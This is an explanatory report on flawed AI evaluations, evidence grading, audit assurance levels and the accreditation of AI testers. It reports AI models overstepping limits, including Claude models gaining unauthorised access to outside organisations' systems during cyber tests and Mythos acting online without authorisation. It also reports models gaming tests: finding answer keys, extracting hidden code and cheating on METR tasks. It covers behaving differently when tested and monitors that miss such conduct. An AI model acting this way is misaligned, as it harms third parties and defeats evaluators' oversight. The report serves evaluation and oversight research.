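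The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones despite their faults. Some of these had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs. But this was the engineers' most frequent choice of fault in only about 69 tasks, so it cannot account for all 105. Models may have guessed what the other tests required or already known the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

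OpenAI had enough information in February to suspect a problem with SWE-bench Pro. Like SWE-bench Verified, it draws its tasks and tests from the histories of real software projects. Programmers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. Before recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI checked it for memorised answers but did not report auditing its tests, although it had just found widespread test faults in SWE-bench Verified. Reviewing even 50 randomly chosen tasks would probably have revealed a fault rate near 30%.

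### FrontierMath's missed errors

FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected set on June 12, after people had checked the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350.

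Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of problems had errors, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about once in 3,500 draws. The second reviewers most likely overlooked many errors, although Epoch may also have counted errors differently in the later review, and it had added problems to the set over time.

A laboratory can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors in some problems and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find only one planted error in eight, an apparent error rate of 5% could mean a true rate of about 40%.

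The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly unchanged, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. The old scores therefore showed fairly well which models were better at these problems but understated how many they could solve. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such an understatement could delay safeguards that take effect when a model reaches a fixed score.

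### Cyber tests with an open internet connection

A fault in a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, which the contractor Irregular had provided, had a live connection. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it until Anthropic searched its past runs.

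Configuration control means recording how a system should be set up and checking that the actual set-up matches. Here, the network configuration differed from the one described in the prompt. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run would have revealed the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of all internet access, live monitoring and a more thorough review of logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

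Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another failed check. In one scenario, the company gave a fictional target a name that matched a real website's address. Its staff normally check that invented names do not belong to anyone, but they missed this one. Someone may also register a name after it passes the check. Irregular now intends to check its scenarios again before each run. It also plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which might have exposed the misunderstanding with Anthropic.

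Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with the same contractor, Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, but has not confirmed a report about what the model changed in the affected company's systems. A shared contractor, like a shared harness, can introduce the same fault into several developers' tests.

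Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, but by Anthropic's account, its three incidents involved three different scenarios. All three incidents involved an open internet connection, so removing the scenario with the unlucky name would not have been enough to fix the problem.

#### Searching past runs

Anthropic began its search and stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

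Anthropic calls the review proactive, but a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic had given no reason to think its own systems would ever have caught it. The sequence of events supports this criticism, because a competitor's disclosure prompted the review.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had missed some runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The runs included a fourth incident, which dated from January.

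Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

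Reading a random sample of transcripts would have been a poor way to catch these incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its account of the changes it made afterwards, that it had mostly run automated reviews on samples after the fact. Checking the network connection takes far less work and covers every run on that set-up.

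#### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It now asks outside organisations that test such models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- isolate the test from the internet by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation
- look for weaknesses in the test environment before starting
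- confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the permitted area
- state which targets and actions the model may and may not use
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. This is a useful safeguard against configuration errors, because the instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open and the claim becomes false.

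Anthropic tested its monitors on the first three incidents. New monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably. An older type of monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed one incident because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. This older monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it. A laboratory that uses a language model to review logs should test it with and without the tested model's reasoning. The results for the new monitors are weaker evidence because Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents.

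Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. This is a sensible temporary measure, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Deliberate access is also risky. In August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had given it internet access.

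### How many errors go unreported

The published cases cannot show how often AI testers make errors or how many errors go unreported. Epoch reviewed its whole problem set, so its 42% figure applies to the whole set, whereas OpenAI looked closely only at tasks that a model had often failed or a filter had flagged. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but that figure includes only known incidents. An organisation that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither.

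Testers are also more likely to investigate an unwelcome result than a pleasing one. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after scores stopped rising quickly. The scoring faults in HCAST and CORE-Bench made strong models look weaker than they were. On SWE-bench Pro, the rapid rise to 80.3% looked like progress, although the best model must have passed many broken tasks. Faults that inflate a model's score may be less common, or testers may look for them less often.

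Some errors become public only by chance. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had agreed to share transcripts with METR. Otherwise, it might never have looked at those runs again.

### How openly each organisation corrected its results

| Organisation | Notice of the fault | Corrected results | Earlier results | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | One line on March 3; full explanation on March 20 | Recalculated time horizons | Replaced under the same version number | Analysis code and raw data |
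| OpenAI | A detailed post on each audit | No corrected scores | OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro | The benchmarks' public tasks |
| Epoch AI | Warning on May 11; changelog on June 12 | New scores for selected models | Version 1 still available through a link | Twelve public problems |
| Anthropic | First report on July 30, with later follow-ups | Four incidents instead of three; no corrected test scores | Later report revises the first | One incident transcript |

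Epoch gave the clearest notice to anyone with an old score. It warned readers a month before the corrected set was ready, gave the new set its own version number and kept the old set available. However, outsiders cannot check most of its corrections because nearly all the test problems are private.

METR's correction is easier to check but also easier to miss. The list of updates on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions only a "regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without the size of the change. The page keeps the original Time Horizon 1.0 results beside the current version, 1.1, but METR did not give the March correction its own version number. Readers therefore need the date of a figure labelled "Time Horizon 1.1" to know whether it includes the correction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends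 a numbering system under which the corrected version would have been 1.1.1.

OpenAI explained the faults in detail but did not replace the old scores. It could have recalculated them without the broken tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues did for the airline benchmark, though this would not have removed the effect of memorised answers. OpenAI's February post still recommends SWE-bench Pro, so a reader who misses the July post may follow advice that OpenAI has withdrawn.

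Anthropic had to correct its interpretation as well as its count. In July it described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure, and wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. ISO/IEC 17025 would have required Anthropic to label the July explanation as an opinion and state its basis.

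In its July and August reports, Anthropic did not address whether internet access had changed any test scores, although an accredited laboratory would have had to. A model with access might have looked up a solution or wasted time on systems unrelated to the task.

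## Grading the evidence and stating its limits

Most people who act on a test result see only the published report and cannot read the logs, rerun the test or ask another laboratory to check it. An **evidence grade** is a level of confidence assigned by published criteria, which readers can use to judge how far to rely on a claim. A **statement of limitation** describes what the result does not cover and what could make it wrong.

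### How medicine grades evidence

Many writers of medical guidelines use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers gather the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and rate their confidence in the combined answer as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which follow patients without random assignment, usually start at low, because the patients who took the drug may already have differed from the others.

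Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons. GRADE does not cover AI tests, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Reason to lower the grade | Example from medicine | Similar weakness in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew which patients had the drug | The grader passes harmful answers that open with a warning |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | Two institutes run the same scenarios and get very different scores |
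| Indirectness | The trial enrolled younger patients than those who will take the drug | The laboratory tested an early snapshot instead of the released model |
| Imprecision | The trial had too few patients | The benchmark has only 30 tasks |
| Publication bias | Companies published only the favourable trials | The developer ran six tests and published one |

Reviewers can raise the grade of observational studies if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

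AI testers could not adopt GRADE unchanged, because they have no agreed ranking of test designs to set the starting grade and rarely have several studies to combine. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results for 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. A grade for AI test evidence would therefore usually cover the work of a single organisation.

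The grade should also apply to a particular claim, because one test can support some claims much better than others. Suppose an agent breaks into one of 40 test servers, and the log confirms that it did not cheat. This result is strong evidence that the agent can break into a server, but weak evidence that it could not break into the other 39 with better tools.

### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level indicates how deeply the auditor looked and how much they took on trust.

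| Level | Time and access | Auditor | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | One organisation or small team, with standard conflict-of-interest disclosures | In three weeks of API testing, the auditor found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
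| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and industry | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
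| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data; authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring system or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

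Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard the two highest levels as not yet feasible. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost \$300,000–\$600,000, an AAL-2 audit \$1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

Higher levels are meant to rule out more of what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might test a company's public service thoroughly but miss a more capable version of the model that the company uses internally. Configuration changes cause similar errors, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to expire when these change materially.

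Unlike a GRADE rating, an AAL describes the depth of the audit, and a deep audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The level also does not establish that the auditor's harness and grader work. A team could have months of access and many interviews and still report a wrong score because its code cut off long answers. Readers would need both the assurance level and some account of measurement quality.

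The paper mentions early AAL-1 pilots and classifies some recent assessments as AAL-1. The scheme's designers made this classification, and they include staff of METR and Apollo Research, organisations that might be hired for such audits. It shows that evaluators can already do AAL-1 work, but it is not evidence that readers judge results better when a report states its level.

### Restricting claims when a model may recognise the test

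Even an auditor with extensive access can be misled if the model behaves differently during tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence of this. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that its questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has examined models' internal activity for signs that they recognise tests. It found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

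The **evaluation differential** (ED) measures the effect on behaviour:

ED = *P*_T − *P*_D,

where *P*_T is the average score when the tasks look like a test and *P*_D is the average when they look like ordinary use. An overall average cannot reveal this difference. A chatbot that refuses every harmful request in test-like settings and none in ordinary ones has the same average as a chatbot that refuses half in both.

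Suppose a test finds that a model schemes (covertly pursues its own aims) in 5% of runs (*P*_T), and its developer claims that the rate in real use (*P*_D) is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use than in the test, the ED is −20 points. The estimated rate in real use is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the test appears to support a claim that is probably false. In general, a claim that *P*_D is at most τ fails when ED is less than *P*_T − τ.

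Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four types according to what remains of them once an auditor has looked for such a difference.

| Type | Typical claim | What the laboratory can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The model can do this | It did so under the tested conditions |
| ED-degraded | The model does this 5% of the time | A weaker statement, perhaps only that the rate in use is higher or lower than 5% |
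| ED-inverted | The model does this at most 10% of the time, but tests suppress the behaviour | Only the rate under test; the claim about real use has to go |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | A provisional statement, with a note of what evidence would settle it |

Their procedure for classifying a claim is called **TRACE** (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). An auditor who applied it to the bank's chatbot would go through these steps:

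1. Write down the exact claim, for example that the chatbot refuses at least 90% of harmful requests from customers, and define a refusal.
2. Prepare two versions of each task, one in the format of the original test and one inside a realistic customer conversation. People who do not know which is which then try to tell them apart.
3. Look for signs that the model recognises the test, in its answers, its written reasoning and, with enough access, its internal activity.
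4. Run the realistic versions on the same model version and estimate the ED with its uncertainty. Then remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones affect the behaviour.
5. Publish the original claim beside the restricted one, with the reason for the change.

If the chatbot refused 94% of requests in the original format and 86% in realistic conversations, the auditor would have to withdraw the 90% claim. The grader must apply the same standard to both formats, because a grader that is stricter with long conversations could produce the same gap.

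Choosing the realistic conversations is the hardest part. A model may notice cues that people miss, so it may be able to tell the test and realistic versions apart even when raters cannot. Some tasks, such as competition problems, have no counterpart in ordinary use. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose conditions in which its model does well. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors or the organisations that use the model to help decide. They also warn that a developer may reword a claim until it avoids the "inverted" category.

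A proposed **claim registry** would keep published claims up to date. Every claim in a system card would have an identifier linked to its scoring method, test conditions, evidence and current status. An auditor could then restrict one claim without rewriting the whole card. The registry could also have flagged that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE only to incidents that developers had already published. In one, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to scheme less, and its rate of covert behaviour in tests fell. The rate rose again when they suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested. Under TRACE, the claim that covert behaviour fell in tests still stands, but the claim that it would fall equally in real use does not. None of the cases included new measurements in realistic conditions, and Vishwarupe and colleagues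 name a full audit with a developer as the next priority. It is therefore unknown whether two auditors using TRACE independently would choose similar conditions and reach the same classification.

### What a statement of limitation should contain

The NIST AI 800-2 draft takes a simpler approach that any laboratory can use now. Its Practice 3.3, "Report Qualified Claims", covers how to word conclusions. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise benchmark results beyond their scope.

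Consider this invented claim: "Independent testing proves that Model Q cannot carry out cyberattacks." No test could support it, because a laboratory cannot try every attack with every tool. A properly limited version might read:

> In August 2026, an agent built on Model Q 2.1 solved 6 of 40 hacking tasks at least once in ten attempts. It solved none of the eight tasks that involved several computers. We did not test it against live company networks, and better tools or prompts could raise its score.

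The accompanying statement of limitation would supply the details.

| Item | Invented entry for Model Q |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Snapshot of July 28; the developer later released version 2.2, which we did not test |
| Access granted | Three weeks of API access, including the model's written reasoning; no access to its weights |
| Elicitation effort | 120 staff hours, twelve prompts and one scaffold; no further training of the model |
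| Safeguards | Off for the reported score; with safeguards on, the agent refused 31 of the 40 tasks |
| Tasks excluded | Five of the 45 planned tasks, because their servers failed; the plan had no tasks that involved deceiving people |
| Uncertainty | 15% of tasks solved; 95% interval 7% to 29%, which covers the choice of tasks but not the choice of scaffold |
| Signs of test recognition | The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 48 of 400 attempts; we did not measure the effect |
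| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the test and checked the report for trade secrets |
| Date of validity | February 28, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |

Some of these entries could change a reader's conclusion. If the agent had solved all five excluded tasks, it would have scored 11 out of 45, or 24%, on the original plan. The entry on elicitation matters because a low score may reflect either the model's limits or a lack of effort by the testers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, points out that many reports leave unclear which is the case. It also warns that publishing only results with safeguards on may make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

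### Limitations in published reports

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an unusually good example, because its limitations change the main result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

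| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. It shows how uncertain the result is under METR's standard rule, but not how much the result depends on that rule. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. For comparison, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

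METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard figure, 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was unremarkable.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The time horizon and the threshold judgement are separate claims with different support, so they should be graded separately. The time horizon would get a very low grade. The threshold judgement has more support, but some of that evidence came from OpenAI,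 the company under assessment.

METR also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR writes that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The post lists the access METR received, which included two versions of the model and the model's unedited reasoning. This fits the description of AAL-1 fairly well, although METR does not assign a level.

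METR's post lacks two items from the Model Q table: the hours spent on elicitation and a date or condition on which the conclusions would lapse. METR also reports that the model reasoned about the test environment, but it does not estimate the effect on the score. It adds that if future models misbehave less visibly, an outside test before release could not show whether they had improved or learned to avoid detection. Establishing that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

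The government institutes have also stated useful limits on their results. UK AISI declined to judge whether model B4 could solve the hacking tasks that the model had refused to try, but B4 is anonymous, so readers cannot apply the finding to a product. CAISI included a caveat about its cheating percentages, without which a reader could take a low figure as proof that a model rarely cheats.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 sets sound limits on its refusal scores by stating the configuration behind each one and warning against comparing them with scores in earlier cards. But Anthropic chose the test, ran it and published the result, so a reader also has to weigh that conflict of interest.

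### How often reports leave out the details

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, including some from developers, METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. For each of nine kinds of information, a report received 2 points for comprehensive coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, not how well the organisations ran their tests.

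Eighteen of the 20 reports discussed limitations, and eight did so comprehensively. Far fewer gave the details a reader would need to judge the testers and their working conditions:

| Information | Reports that included it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Resources, such as model access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| Auditors' background | 3 |
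| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| Conditions that would make the result obsolete | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered contracts or conflicts mostly described the people recruited for human baselines, not the main testing team. The UK and US institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 received full marks for limitations but none for conflicts and selection. OpenAI's own system card for o1 also received no points for conflicts. It received only 1 point for limitations because it discussed gaps in what the company had tested more than weaknesses in its methods.

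The sample is small, and Staufer and colleagues chose the reports themselves. The sample also predates recent documents such as METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have scored points for its note on independence. The survey is good evidence that reports from leading organisations often omitted these details, but not of how often they omit them now.

Reuel and colleagues cover far more results with a much simpler check. They looked for a few settings needed to repeat a test: temperature, maximum output length and, for agents, some further details. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one. Temperature was missing for 93.9%, and all the agent tests lacked a recorded plan and limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside parties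 supplied 16.6% of them on average.

These figures may overstate how much laboratories fail to disclose. Some of the data came from automated copies of leaderboards, which often have no space for settings such as temperature. A laboratory may have reported the temperature in an appendix that never reached the database. Leaderboard readers would still lack the information, but linking the score to the original report would fix this. The survey also covers AI benchmarks in general. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

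Model documentation is also uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% described uses the model was unsuitable for. Model cards are not test reports, so this is only indirect evidence about safety testing.

### Do grades and caveats help readers?

A single grade can hide different weaknesses. Suppose two laboratories' refusal tests both receive a "low" grade, one because it has only 30 requests and the other because its grader counts apologies as refusals. The first test needs more requests, and the second needs a new grader. A customer who saw only the grades could not tell which laboratory had the more serious problem.

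GRADE reviewers give their reasons for lowering a grade, and Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor could miss at each level. Instead of an overall grade, Reuel and colleagues show four separate signals: whether someone could repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with others. This preserves the distinctions but leaves a hurried reader to combine them. None of the signals covers whether the test measured the right thing, so the apology-counting test could do well on all four if its laboratory documented it carefully. A grade for each claim, with the main reason beside it, would be short enough to use and would still show what needs fixing.

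The other objection is that few people read long caveats. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers have little time or technical background and often read reports only at a high level. The intended audience also extends beyond policymakers, since NIST invited comments on its draft from business decision-makers and procurement specialists. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that the practice on qualified claims should take non-technical readers into account.

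One answer is to publish the same limitations at two lengths. By default, the website built by Reuel and colleagues shows a plain summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings. If the temperature and output limit are missing, for example, this view lists both, while the summary says "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People they interviewed liked the format, and one said it saved a great deal of time, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether it helps readers draw better conclusions.

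Press coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a caveat can reach a wide audience if it is attached to the result. Both eWeek and Transformer put METR's doubts in their headlines. The case was unusual because the range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours was itself news, and a note about a missing system prompt would probably have received less attention. Still, laboratories can make the most important limitation harder to omit by stating it in the same sentence as the result, as in "11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 if it counts as success."

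## Accreditation of AI testers and the evidence that it works

A bank that can't judge the quality of a test report can at least check whether the firm that wrote it is accredited. Two organisations began offering accreditation to AI testers in 2026. CREST, a non-profit cybersecurity body, opened applications in August for firms that test the security of AI systems, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation announced its first five accredited firms on October 14. Both have said what they assess, but the schemes are too new for anyone to know whether accredited firms get more accurate results than others.

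### How one country recognises another's accreditation

A laboratory usually gets its accreditation from a national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or NATA in Australia. Accreditation bodies from other countries check the national body, a process called peer evaluation. Bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement (MRA), under which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. An Australian importer can then rely on a British laboratory's report without sending someone to inspect the laboratory.

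Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a separate one for certification bodies. NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026) explains that the two organizations merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which became fully operational on January 1, 2026. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* confirms that Global ACI's single mutual recognition arrangement (MRA) replaced both arrangements.

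Laboratories kept their recognition after the merger. Singapore's national accreditation body, SAC, became a full member of Global ACI, and the accreditations it had issued under the ILAC arrangement remain recognised. Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives May 1, 2027 as the target date for introducing a common mark for accredited organisations.

The AI Verify Foundation runs AI TAP, Singapore's accreditation programme for AI testers, so the programme doesn't gain international recognition from SAC's membership. A bank in London that receives a report from a firm accredited by AI TAP would have to decide for itself how much weight to give the accreditation.

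Mutual recognition also doesn't make two laboratories' scores interchangeable. Two accredited laboratories' scores could differ as much as the Singapore and Korean institutes' did if the laboratories used different scaffolds and their accreditation bodies had approved both scaffolds.

### What Singapore's programme assesses

AI TAP is open to companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five criteria:

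- technical competence in the specific tests the firm claims to offer
- a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- financial sustainability
- operational readiness and capacity
- a match between the firm's declared business and its actual capabilities.

The first criterion is the most directly relevant to whether the firm's results are right. Assessors compare the firm's tests with guidelines such as the Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the kit covers five key risks in language models, the tests suited to each, and ways to interpret the results. The financial and operational criteria help customers avoid firms that might close mid-contract, but a solvent, well-staffed firm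 can still use a bad grader.

AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that each firm is recognised for specific kinds of testing, not for every type of AI system. The bank should therefore check that a firm's recognised competencies include refusal tests before hiring it.

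AI Verify Foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences between deployments or the risks of connecting a system to other companies' software. Those connections may be the most dangerous part of a chatbot that can look up accounts and move money, so a bank would need to ask for separate tests of them.

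The foundation also aims both to ensure that testers are competent and to build up a supply of testing firms, and it may introduce accredited firms to customers. The two aims could conflict, because an accreditor that wants more firms in the market has a reason to be lenient. Peer evaluation of the kind that UKAS and NATA undergo would provide an outside check on the foundation's decisions.

### What CREST assesses

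CREST's Security Testing of AI standard concerns attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that make a chatbot reveal customer data. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), assessors examine a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its individual testers, its methods, governance, quality controls and tools, its procedures for identifying risks specific to AI, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Examining the evidence is especially useful because the firm must show how it reached a finding as well as what it found.

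The standard covers the whole system. A firm that tests the bank's chatbot should consider the chatbot's system prompt, memory, data sources, tools and plugins, and any other software that acts on its answers. Testing only the underlying model would miss a weakness in the tool that transfers money.

Applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. This ensures that a firm has ordinary security skills before it tests AI, but it excludes firms that want to test only language models. Both CREST members and other firms can apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. When the standard came out on August 25, one member firm announced plans to seek accreditation.

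Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with another that CREST introduced in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names ten firms with the July accreditation, which recognises the responsible use of AI *in* penetration testing. For example, a firm might use a language model to search a company's website for weaknesses. The July accreditation shows that the firm supervises the model properly, but not that it knows how to attack a chatbot.

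AI TAP and Security Testing of AI suit a bank that wants its chatbot tested, but they are not aimed at laboratories that measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon or hack a power company. A firm could be very good at finding hidden instructions in documents and still not know how to measure what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

### "Aligned" is not the same as accredited

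A testing firm that describes its quality system as "aligned with ISO/IEC 17025" is making the claim itself, whereas accreditation means that outside assessors have examined its work. The firm's claim can still be true and useful, as the firm may keep full logs, check its grader and investigate its mistakes as the standard requires.

A customer can check a firm's accreditation by asking for the name of the accreditation body, the accreditation number and the scope. If the scope doesn't list chatbot tests, the accreditation doesn't cover them. A firm without accreditation can still support its claims about its testing by publishing an internal audit or letting the customer trace a sample of scores back to the logs.

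### Testers, products and management systems

Companies can also obtain certificates for their AI products or for how they manage AI, but these cover different things from a tester's accreditation. The British Standards Institution (BSI) offers several, and Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that BSI launched on October 14, 2026.

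| What the assessor examines | Example | What a customer can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A testing firm | AI TAP; CREST's Security Testing of AI | Assessors found the firm competent in certain kinds of test | Whether any particular chatbot is safe |
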